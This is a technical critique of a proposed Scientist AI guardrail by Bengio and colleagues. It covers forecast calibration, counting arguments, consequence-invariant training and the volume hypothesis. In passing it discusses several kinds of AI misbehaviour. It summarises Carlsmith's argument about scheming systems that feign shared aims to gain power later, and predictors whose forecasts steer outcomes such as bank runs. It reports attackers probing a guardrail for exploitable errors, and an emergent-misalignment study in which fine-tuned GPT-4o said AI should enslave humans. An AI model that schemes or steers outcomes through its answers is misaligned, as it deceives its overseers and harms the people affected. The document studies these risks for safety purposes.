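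A loss based on log-odds would penalize the mistake much more heavily. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of loss open, but it isn't obvious how to train on this one without already knowing the posterior. They don't claim that a low total loss rules out dangerous errors, so their bound compares predictors within loss bands.

### When real questions differ from training questions

Under Assumption 4.13, the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask once the system is in use. More exactly, the share of these questions on which the predictor differs from the posterior by more than some tolerance shrinks to zero as training continues, and the tolerance shrinks to zero too.

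This allows errors on rare questions to persist for a long time. Suppose that partway through training, 0.01% of real questions still fall outside the tolerance. The predictor could then be wrong every time about a hazard that comes up in only 0.005% of questions, or one in 20,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident answers to rare questions may remain after any finite amount of training. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when an experiment reaches conditions nobody had tested.

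The tolerance is also measured in ordinary probability, not log-odds. An answer within 0.001 of the posterior could put a risk of 1 in 1,000 at 1 in a million, an error of 6.9 in log-odds. Convergence therefore helps a guardrail detect small risks only if the tolerance is well below those risks.

The paper uses this assumption to derive a property called epistemic caution, which means that the predictor is rarely confident about something the posterior leaves uncertain. For instance, it should rarely give a probability below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. Any such failure is a gap of more than one percentage point, so the property follows almost immediately from the assumption and gives no extra reason to believe that the predictor will be cautious on unusual questions.

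Training can only reduce errors on the questions it asks. If no question is more than M times as common in deployment as in training, then

share of errors in deployment ≤ M × share of errors in training

Suppose the predictor errs on 1 in 100,000 training questions and M is 1,000. The error rate in deployment can then reach 1%, or about 100 errors in 10,000 answers, compared with 0.1 at the training rate. An outbreak could easily make questions about one disease a thousand times as common as before. If users ask about something that no training question covered, no finite M exists, and the formula gives no limit.

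People who want harmful answers can make the shift worse by searching for errors. If the predictor errs on 1 in 100,000 questions, a program that tried a million varied questions would find about ten that produce errors, and an attacker could then ask those ten repeatedly. Bengio's idea of rejecting questions on which the predictor is unreliable would help only if the predictor's reliability estimates stayed accurate on the questions the search found.

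### How well stated probabilities match outcomes

No one has trained a full Scientist AI, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary language models. Researchers often measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), people with exceptional forecasting records typically score 0.15 to 0.20, and the combined forecasts of prediction markets often score 0.12 to 0.18.

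*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three language models with the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website. It reports scores for 568 resolved questions and for 414 labeled "clean", presumably because the models could not have learned the answers in training. If the 414 are a subset of the 568, readers can calculate the scores for the other 154.

| Forecaster | All 568 questions | 414 clean questions | Other 154 (calculated) |
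|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.161 | 0.212 | 0.024 |
| Second model | 0.183 | 0.242 | 0.024 |
| Third model | 0.182 | 0.248 | 0.005 |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 | 0.100 | 0.041 |

On the clean questions, two of the three models barely beat always answering 50%. On the other questions, all three beat the community, and one was almost perfect. The most likely explanation is that the models had already seen many of those answers. An average over all 568 questions hides how badly the models did on unfamiliar ones.

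All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were. Events to which they assigned a probability of about 50% usually happened less often than that. As in the earlier chemistry example, such overestimates do not necessarily make a guardrail cautious.

Accuracy also varies by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tests GPT-5 and three other models without web search on 150 questions, divided equally among categories, and concludes that forecasting ability depends on what is asked. Stronger models released since then may do better. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tries to rule out leaked answers by asking each question as of a past date that falls after the model's training data end, and having the model do its research in an archive.

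A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be seriously overconfident, as that paper points out. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster answers either 99% or 1% and is on the right side nine times out of ten. Its Brier score is 0.098, slightly better than the Metaculus community's on the clean questions. But the events it puts at 1% happen 10% of the time, so it understates their log-odds by 2.4. Conversely, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) notes that probabilities can match outcome rates on average without being useful, as they would here if the forecaster always answered 50%.

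The score can be split to show this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which uses 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, applies a standard decomposition:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual rates, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes are split. For the overconfident forecaster, reliability is 0.008, resolution is 0.16 and uncertainty is 0.25. Understating the risk tenfold therefore adds only 0.008 to the score, less than a tenth of the total.

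None of these question sets is large enough to check very small probabilities. Suppose a model assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 to each of 568 independent events whose true probability was 1 in 10,000. There would be a 94% chance that none of them happened, in which case the model would look perfect.

A guardrail needs accurate changes in probability as well as accurate probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test of this using evidence from biology. The test sorts a model's updates by size and checks how often the hypotheses turn out to be supported. Among hypotheses with similar starting odds, those whose odds the model raised tenfold should have ten times the odds of being supported as those whose odds it hardly changed. This is close to what a guardrail needs, but the test covers updates on new evidence, whereas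 a guardrail has to estimate the effect of releasing an answer.

These tests cover public events or research findings, not the effects of a model's own answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor about such effects by staging small cases in which a released forecast can influence the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. Developers could reserve some of these cases for testing. They might show a forecast of rain to a random half of 1,000 commuters, count the umbrellas in each group, and compare the difference with the predictor's estimate. Such a trial would work only for common and harmless effects, so developers would still have to extrapolate to rare disasters.

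## Arguing that dangerous predictors are rare before training

A predictor with low total loss can still make dangerous errors, so the certificate depends on what share of predictors with similar loss make them. Theorem 5.26 uses R_shell, the largest such share in any loss band before training. Sampling can't confirm that the share is very small, because finding a one-in-a-billion predictor would take about a billion random networks. Bengio and colleagues instead base their argument that dangerous predictors are rare on the kind of harm they have in mind.

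### Why errors that fit together should be rare

Most of the errors a predictor could make are unrelated to the harmful event. A long harmful plan gets past the guardrail only if the predictor errs on the guardrail's questions about that plan and nearly all of those errors understate the risk. The predictor's other answers also have to stay good enough that people keep using it. A predictor that is wrong about almost everything has a higher loss, so it belongs to a different band. Bengio and colleagues conclude that only a tiny share of the predictors in any one band have the errors needed to let such a plan through.

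The example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the guardrail would have to repeatedly misjudge its replies as safe across many different conversations. With 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes, which gives the earlier figure of 10^−20,000.

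Even if any 5,000 of these 10,000 mistakes were enough to cause the harm, the share would still be only about 10^−7,000.

Bengio and colleagues treat independence only as a heuristic, because R_shell is the actual share of predictors with the whole pattern, regardless of how their errors are related. The argument therefore still needs a reason to think the errors are mostly unrelated.

### The geometric version

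Lemma B.5, in an appendix to the paper, replaces the assumption of independent errors with the assumption that the errors point in a random direction. A predictor's errors form a vector from the honest posterior, in a space with one dimension for each question. If the loss is the squared length of this vector, all predictors with the same loss lie on a sphere. The lemma assumes that they are spread evenly over it.

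Let d be the number of dimensions and m the number that matter for harm. The danger score is the share of the arrow's squared length that lies along those m dimensions. Its average is m/d, because no direction is special. In high dimensions, the score is almost always very close to its average. The lemma says that for any v above m/d,

chance of a score of at least v ≤ exp[−(d/2) × D(v ‖ m/d)]

where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for an event with only two outcomes.

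The paper gives no numerical example, so the numbers here are this report's own calculations. With a million dimensions, 100 of which matter for harm, the average score is 0.0001. If a predictor counts as dangerous when its score reaches 0.01, a dangerous predictor has at least 100 times the average share of its error in the harmful dimensions. The formula then gives a bound of about e^−18,100.

That bound is too small to be right. The lemma's proof writes the score as X/(X + Y), where X is the sum of the squares of 100 standard normal variables and Y is the same sum for the other 999,900. Since Y is always close to 999,900, a score of 0.01 requires X to be about 10,100. The chance of that is about e^−4,750, which is far larger than e^−18,100. The formula seems to have the two arguments of D in the wrong order. With D(m/d ‖ v), the bound is about e^−4,744, which agrees with the direct calculation.

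This slip doesn't affect Theorem 5.26, which doesn't use the lemma, and e^−4,744 is still only about 10^−2,060. The bound also stays tiny if there are many ways to cause harm. Even if every possible set of 100 questions out of the million were a separate way to cause harm, there would be about e^1,018 of them, and adding up their chances would give a bound of about e^−3,726.

The even spread over the sphere matters much more. If errors on the harmful dimensions are typically larger than errors elsewhere, and the other numbers stay the same, the chances are as follows.

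| Typical error on harmful dimensions, relative to others | Average danger score | Chance of a score of at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0001 | About 10^−2,064 |
| 5 times as large | 0.0025 | About 10^−37 |
| 7 times as large | 0.005 | About 2 in a billion |
| 10 times as large | 0.01 | About 45% |

By the last row, the average score has reached the danger level and the bound is useless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, saying that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which a predictor's answers can change a lot with little effect on the loss.

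Errors about rare harms could easily be of this kind. In the earlier example, understating a risk of 1 in 100,000 by a factor of ten added only 0.000014 nats to the predictor's loss on that question. Predictors in the same band can therefore differ widely in such errors. These directions would no longer be flat if the loss heavily penalized errors in log-odds.

The bound also becomes vacuous when the loss is high. Suppose that danger requires a typical error of 0.1 on each of the 100 harmful questions, or a total squared error of 1. In a band where the typical error across all million questions is 0.01, the total squared error is 100, so the danger score has to reach 0.01 for a predictor to be dangerous. In a band where the typical error is 0.1, the total is 10,000 and the score only has to reach 0.0001, which is the average. An ordinary predictor in that band makes errors as large on the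 harmful questions as on the others, which is large enough to be dangerous.

The score doesn't distinguish errors that understate harm from errors that overstate it, so this somewhat exaggerates the problem. If each error were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that all 100 understated the harm would be about 10^−30. But one network produces all these answers from the same weights, so its errors are unlikely to be independent.

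### Errors with a shared cause

A small chance of a common cause can outweigh an astronomically small chance of coincidence. Return to the chatbot, and suppose that one predictor in 1,000 has a bias that makes each of the 10,000 mistakes 99.99% likely. The share of predictors that make every mistake is then at least

0.001 × 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.0004

This probability is about 1 in 2,700, instead of 1 in 10^20,000. (The calculation is not from the paper.) The average error rate would not reveal the difference. If the other 999 predictors each make a given mistake 0.9% of the time, the average over all 1,000 is still about 1%. Looking at pairs of mistakes would reveal more, because any two would occur in the same predictor about 11 times as often as they would if mistakes were independent.

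The farm rule in the well example is one such cause. A chatbot guardrail might likewise have learned to classify polite replies as harmless, and that one mistake could affect thousands of conversations.

Software engineers faced the same question about programs written by different people. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The method dates to 1978. People are trying it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs.

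Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. It described a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and then ran on a million more.

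Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, whereas their individual failure rates imply about 126 such tests if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. Under independence, the expected number of tests with eight or more failures is less than one trillionth. The independence assumption was therefore far less accurate for eight failures than for two, and the chatbot calculation multiplies 10,000 probabilities.

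The programmers had made similar mistakes without copying each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved at least two programs, and the shared failures included programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

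Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application and don't claim that N-version programming never works. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Still, the result seems to apply more strongly to a predictor, because all of a network's answers come from the same weights and data, whereas the students worked separately.

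The assumption of independence is also hard to justify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify it for software that must almost never fail, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Shares like 10^−20,000 are far smaller than anything they considered testable.

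### A guardrail that sees no difference

The simplest shared cause is a predictor that gives the same answer to every question about harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers start the network with log-odds near zero, so that all its probabilities are near 50%. They argue that this favors safety because the predictor would have to move far from its starting point, to a very low probability of harm, to miss a danger.

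This would be true if the guardrail's decision depended only on the level of risk, but the guardrail compares the risk with and without a release. If the predictor gives 50% in both cases, the estimated rise is zero, and the guardrail releases the answer for any limit α above zero. Random variation would rarely change this. If the untrained network's log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimated rise exceeds a limit of 0.5 for fewer than one in a trillion questions.

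That may be harmless when the predictor is checking its own answers, because an untrained network answers about 50% to everything, which gives people no useful information. But when the predictor screens another system, as in the chatbot example and LawZero's first intended use, an untrained guardrail would accept every reply. If the chatbot would cause the harm without a guardrail, nearly every untrained predictor is dangerous, and R_shell is close to 1. Since C_bad is at least 1 when any band contains dangerous predictors, the theorem's bound would be close to 1 or above it.

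Even if such a predictor has a high loss, that doesn't make R_shell small, because the worst band may be one with high loss. The high loss is still a good reply to the practical worry. Training gives some weight to questions about harm, so it should soon move away from these predictors, and no sensible developer would deploy one.

The band-by-band version of the bound handles this better, because it weights each band by the share of training runs that end there. If only one run in a million ended in the high-loss bands, those bands would add at most one in a million to the total. The developer could no longer claim that predictors are rarely dangerous at every step of training, but could still claim this of the finished predictor. The remaining difficulty would be in the low-loss bands.

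A predictor can have a low loss even if its estimates don't depend on whether an answer is released. In the earlier chemistry example, releasing the answer raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. A predictor that estimates 1 in 10,000 either way has a squared error of at most 0.00000004. The error is much larger when a release has obvious effects. If releasing a forecast raises the chance of a bank run from 20% to 60%, a predictor that still estimates 20% has a squared error of 0.16. Since Bengio and colleagues require training on the effects of releasing answers, a low-loss predictor would have to get the common effects right and could miss only the effects on rare disasters.

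That failure is more specific than ignoring releases altogether, so it should be less common. But a network could have it without 10,000 separate coincidences, just by treating every very small change in risk as zero. Nobody knows what share of low-loss networks do this.

### What should one count?

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith considers a different danger, that of systems that pretend to share people's aims in order to gain power later. He makes the disputed argument that many different goals could lead a system to scheme and still do well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well. There are "more" schemers in this sense, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Bengio and colleagues count in a similar way but reach a much more reassuring conclusion, because dangerous systems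 are rare in the space they consider.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Almost all of these functions give nonsense on new problems, and the share that get even half of them right is about 10^−185,000,000 (calculated here on a log scale, since the essay says that standard tools could not compute it). The counting argument would therefore conclude that a trained network won't learn to add, but trained networks do.

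Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of networks that worked well. So the mistake is to treat every function as equally likely.

Belrose and Pope trace this mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability unless there is a reason to favor some over others. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided. The same problem arises for a guardrail. If we list every possible set of answers to a million questions, the dangerous sets may be a negligible share. If we ask only whether the network pays attention to the release of an answer, there are two possibilities, and the principle gives each 50%. Belrose and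 Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, but their objection to counting applies equally to reassuring counts.

Some replies defend counting but change what is counted. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights. Counting these settings would therefore favor functions that generalize, and the absurd conclusion about addition would not follow.

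A very small network shows how much the choice can matter. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. One indicates whether an answer is released, and the other describes the situation. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts disaster if the total is above zero. If each weight and the constant can be −1, 0 or 1, the 27 possible settings produce 13 different functions.

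| What one counts | Total | Number that ignore the release | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Settings of the weights | 27 | 18 | 67% |

Counting settings doubles the share that ignore the release, because ignoring an input is simple and many settings do it. Of the 27 settings, 12 never predict disaster. In this example, the same preference for simple functions that helps a network learn addition also makes a useless guardrail more common. A function that released only the steps of one elaborate plan would be complex, so counting weights should make it rarer.

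R_shell is defined using the initialization distribution, so the relevant share is of random weight settings, each weighted by how likely the developer's method is to draw it. Lemma B.5 instead spreads predictors evenly over possible answers, which is closer to counting functions. Bengio and colleagues correct for the difference with K_B^μ, the logarithm of the largest factor by which initialization makes dangerous predictors more common than they are under the even spread. They expect this correction to be favorable for networks that start with log-odds near zero, but they don't calculate it.

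The correction could be large enough to cancel the whole bound, which in the example with a million dimensions would take a K_B^μ of about 4,744. For comparison, networks that learn addition depart from an even spread over functions by a factor of about 10^185,000,000, though training accounts for part of this.

Counting weights doesn't settle whether scheming is rare, either. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A description that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that specifies "helpfulness", and the blank can be filled in many ways, most of them bad. The commenter grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system has to track both the truth and its story. Which consideration matters more depends on how strongly real networks favor short descriptions over fast computations.

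The proportion of schemers may also change with the loss. Ordinary random networks can't plan, so almost none of them are schemers. But a predictor close to the honest posterior has to be able to predict what people who plan and deceive will do, so it may contain some of the machinery needed for scheming. It need not use that machinery to choose its own answers, but the scarcity of schemers among ordinary random networks is still weak evidence about the rare ones whose loss is already low.

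*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments, which requires that there be no strong reason to expect the less numerous outcome. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares them to a creationist argument that working proteins are too small a share of all possible proteins to have arisen by chance. Working proteins evolved anyway, because natural selection keeps the changes that work. Training also selects, so even a correct proof that R_shell is tiny would not be enough by itself.

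## Arguing that training does not favour dangerous predictors

Because training selects among networks, the certificate also requires the enrichment factor, C_bad, to be small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be, because nothing in training depends on the effects of a predictor's answers, a property they call consequence-invariance.

### What the rule excludes

The informal version, Requirement 3.36, covers the loss, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions. None of them may favour a predictor because of the consequences of its answers, whether those consequences are observed, predicted or desired.

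Choosing among saved versions of a predictor can favour dangerous ones. Suppose a developer tests two versions, each on 100 shaky banks whose depositors read the forecasts. The first gives every bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors stay calm, and 5 banks fail. The second gives every bank a 99% chance, depositors panic, and 99 fail. The second version has the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.01 against 0.05. A developer who kept the version with the smaller error after deployment would therefore select for bank runs without intending to.

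| Excluded | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes that the answers cause | Training on questions about what an answer would cause |
| Choosing a saved version by its error after deployment | Choosing a saved version by its loss on the fixed dataset |
| Rewarding a predictor for preventing harm | Having separate, audited code withhold harmful answers |
| Rewarding a search or other tool call for its effect on the world | Rewarding a tool call for reducing the loss |

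A reward for preventing harm breaks the rule because it would train the predictor to choose answers for their effects. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude objectives that reward the predictor for its own future performance. A predictor trained on such an objective might give a poor forecast now if that made later events easier to forecast.

The rule applies to one training run at a time, so it doesn't prevent slower selection across runs. If a company trains a new predictor every year and keeps the designs that attract the most subscribers, it selects for the effects of answers on subscribers, even if each run follows the rule.

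### Shuffling the future

A developer can check the training code for an explicit reward, but a preference for certain outcomes could enter less visibly. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a mathematical definition that uses symmetry. A shuffle, σ, matches every possible world one-to-one with a world that has the same past and leaves all prior probabilities unchanged. For example, a shuffle might swap heads and tails in some future coin tosses, along with everything that follows from them.

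Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question the way Q answers the shuffled question. Definition 5.2 has three parts, each of which must hold for every shuffle:

- a predictor is consequence-invariant if Q = σQ
- a loss is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ)
- a training process is consequence-invariant if ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

Here J is the loss, and the last line means that training treats a predictor and its shuffled version alike at every update.

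The honest posterior satisfies the first condition. The dataset D_n lies in the past, so a shuffle doesn't change it, and a shuffle preserves all prior probabilities, P_0. Therefore

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy, σx, D_n) / P_0(σx, D_n) = P_0(y, x, D_n) / P_0(x, D_n) = P_n(y | x)

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a random walk, in which a number, z, repeatedly moves one step left or right. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right. The real probability then equals the published one, except that it never goes below 25% or above 75%. Any forecast between those limits is self-fulfilling, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor could publish 75% whenever z is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. These forecasts would all be accurate, and they would keep z near 10.

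One shuffle reflects this world in a mirror, so that right becomes left and z becomes −z. An invariant predictor has to satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

In other words, its forecasts at z and −z must add up to 100%.

| What the forecasts do | Forecast at z = −5 | Forecast at z = 5 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards 10 from everywhere | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steer towards 0 from everywhere | 75% | 25% | Yes |
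| Steer towards 10 from the right half and −10 from the left half | 25% | 75% | Yes |

The definition rules out steering towards 10 from everywhere, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because the mirror leaves 0 where it is. The table's last case also matters, because if the harmful event were z getting ten steps away from zero in either direction, an invariant predictor could steer towards it from either side.

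In a variant of the example, the positions form a circle, and a random offset at the start makes every position equally likely. A shuffle can then turn any position into any other, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards a particular one. The protection therefore depends on how many shuffles move the harmful event to separate events that the predictor's question language can express. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it. Real disasters seem closer to the zero in the mirror example than to a point on the circle, because it is hard to name even ten other futures that are exactly as likely as a banking collapse and don't include one.

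The protection also depends on the prior. The mirror counts as a shuffle only because the example's prior gives every possible set of published forecasts the same probability. If the prior gave some sets a different probability from their mirror images, the mirror would no longer count as a shuffle, and the definition would no longer forbid steering towards 10.

Training doesn't have to produce invariant predictors. A half-trained network makes lopsided mistakes, so Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the loss and the training process. In the random walk, this guarantees much less. If the starting networks are symmetric as well, training must produce predictors that steer towards 10 exactly as often as predictors that steer towards −10, but both kinds could be common. More generally, if shuffles make k targets interchangeable and no predictor steers towards two of them, the chance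 of getting one that steers towards a given target is at most 1/k. A one-in-a-million guarantee from symmetry alone would take a million interchangeable targets. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

An ordinary neural network probably fails even this requirement on a strict reading. Some shuffles scramble thousands of future coin tosses, and a network that can express a simple forecast may not be able to express the scrambled version. Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement is strong and hard to test from a predictor's behavior, and that they may want to relax it. They argue that a loss that rewards outcomes violates the formal definition in a standard class of cases, but leave the exact relation between the formal and informal versions to future work.

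### How training could still favor danger

Even without any reward for consequences, training can favor dangerous predictors by accident if danger is correlated with something that training does favor. Suppose that of every 10 million predictors in a loss band, 10 are dangerous and 10,000 are "flat", meaning that small changes to their weights barely change the loss. If 5 of the 10 dangerous predictors are flat, then 1 in 2,000 flat predictors is dangerous, compared with one in a million in the whole band. A training method that always ended at a flat predictor would then, without referring to harm at all, make a dangerous predictor 500 times as likely.

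Training methods do favour some weight settings over others with equal loss. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of data to reduce the loss on that batch. According to the review of earlier work in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), the noise from the batches can push training towards flatter and sparser solutions. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies a two-layer network that only has to copy its input. Infinitely many weight settings do this equally well, yet gradient descent reliably favours particular ones because the random batches disturb them less. The choice is harmless there because all of these settings compute the same function, but in a large predictor, settings with equal loss can give different answers about harm.

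Theorem B.10, in an appendix to the 2026 paper, has a term for this effect. For each loss band B and training step t,

dangerous share after training ≤ exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B]

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| d_B Ψ_B | How rare each harmful pattern of errors is if predictors are spread evenly over the band |
| ln N_H(B) | How many different patterns of errors could cause the harm |
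| K_B^μ | How much random initialization favors dangerous predictors, compared with an even spread |
| K_B(t) | How much the features that guide training reveal about which predictors are dangerous |

The first three terms bound the rarity of dangerous predictors at initialization, and K_B(t) is new. The features that guide training include the gradients (the directions and sizes of the proposed adjustments), the remaining errors on training questions and the curvature of the loss. To calculate K_B(t), one finds the combination of feature values with the highest share of dangerous predictors, divides that share by the share in the whole band, and takes the natural logarithm. If flatness were the only feature in the example above, K_B(t) would be ln 500, or about 6.2.

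That would hardly matter in the earlier example with a million questions, 100 of which bear on harm, where the dangerous share was at most e^−3,726. But K_B(t) can grow as the dangerous share shrinks. If the share were exactly e^−3,726 and some combination of features occurred only in dangerous predictors, K_B(t) would be 3,726 and the bound would be 1, so the initial rarity of dangerous predictors would give no protection if training picked out exactly those predictors.

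Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) to grow roughly in proportion to the number of coordinated errors the harm requires, rather than the much larger number of possible questions, but they do not derive this. With 100 such errors, the bound in the example would survive only if K_B(t) stayed below about 37 nats per error.

The size of K_B(t) also depends on how finely the features are described. The gradient of a large network is a list of billions of numbers, and two different predictors would almost never have the same list. Features described in this much detail identify the individual predictor, which gives K_B(t) its largest possible value. A coarser description, such as the overall size of the gradient, makes K_B(t) smaller. However, the theorem also assumes that training changes the shares within a band only through the listed features, which is hard to believe when the list is short.

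A large K_B(t) does not always mean that training favours dangerous predictors. Training has to include questions about harm, so a predictor that understates harm will usually make visible errors on some of them, and the updates should reduce those errors. K_B(t) is large in this case too, because it measures only whether the features reveal the danger, not whether training moves towards or away from it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is a worst-case measure. They also suggest that adding controlled noise to training might dilute an accidental preference for dangerous predictors, but say that this needs study.

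### Trained networks compared with random ones

No one has measured C_bad for a large predictor, but researchers have compared small trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. If both groups behave alike, training adds little bias of its own. According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also work well on new data, so gradient descent finds good networks mainly because they are common.

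The largest of these comparisons, by number of networks, supports the hypothesis. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on two-class problems, including images and film reviews. They generally stopped training each network once it made no errors on the training data, then recorded its answers on test examples to measure how often training produced each pattern of answers. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide random networks exactly, to estimate how often random networks that fit the data would produce each pattern.

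The frequencies of different patterns under random sampling closely matched those under training, for several types of network and several versions of gradient descent. Under random sampling, the patterns' probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the few patterns that dominated also dominated under training. Settings such as the batch size had small but measurable effects.

This suggests an enrichment factor not far from 1 for common patterns of answers, but it is much weaker evidence about rare ones. Suppose a dangerous pattern has a probability of 10^−20 among random networks that fit the data, and it never appears in a million trained networks. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that training produces the pattern fewer than about three times in a million. Training could therefore still make it 3 × 10^14 times as common as it is among the random networks.

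Other experiments sample random networks directly. Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), concluded that networks can generalize well without help from gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024) then drew random weights until a network fit all its training data, and found that these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. They argue that initialization and loss scaling explain the earlier result. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), making the networks wider helped gradient descent but not random sampling in some of Peleg and Hein's settings.

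Their experiments used two-class problems with at most 32 training examples, because random guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If each guessed answer has an even chance of being right, all 32 will be right about once in 4 billion tries.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They studied three networks with 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights, with each weight either −1 or 1. The networks classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing after training on 30, 300 or 600 examples. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This would explain the conflicting results, since Peleg and Hein used very little data, while Yang and colleagues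 (2026), whose results supported the volume hypothesis, used much more.

The trend with more data is encouraging for a predictor trained on an enormous dataset, but the network's size may have the opposite effect. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simple setting, random sampling generalizes worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. Pakman and colleagues report that in one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the advantage of typical random solutions also disappeared once the network was wide enough. Large language models are much wider and deeper than any network in these experiments, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

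These studies also measure accuracy on ordinary test examples and don't look for rare, coordinated errors. Trained networks mostly did better than random ones where the two differed, but a training method can improve average accuracy and still favour predictors that treat every tiny change in risk as zero. To learn much about C_bad, we would need to compare trained and random networks on questions about harm, within a narrow loss band.

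### The starting point matters

Gradient descent can also reach bad solutions from a bad starting point. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels and then switched to the correct ones. Without explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, the networks learned the correct labels but did poorly on new images. With regularization, the training on random labels did no lasting harm to their performance.

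Such solutions seem hard to find from a random start. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes earlier experiments that deliberately produced bad networks by adding wrongly labeled examples to the training data. These networks still fit the correctly labeled examples but occupied much smaller regions of weight space than networks from ordinary training, which may explain why ordinary training doesn't produce them. Both results support LawZero's decision to start from random weights instead of an existing language model.

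### Emergent misalignment

The argument fits least well with evidence from language models that learned bad behavior from a fixed dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

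This was ordinary supervised learning, in which the model learned to reproduce the examples. Nothing rewarded it for what its answers caused, so the procedure followed the informal rule against consequence-dependent signals. That rule is therefore not enough by itself to prevent broad harmful behavior. Training on one narrow kind of bad answer also changed answers on many other subjects, which is evidence against treating errors in different areas as unrelated.

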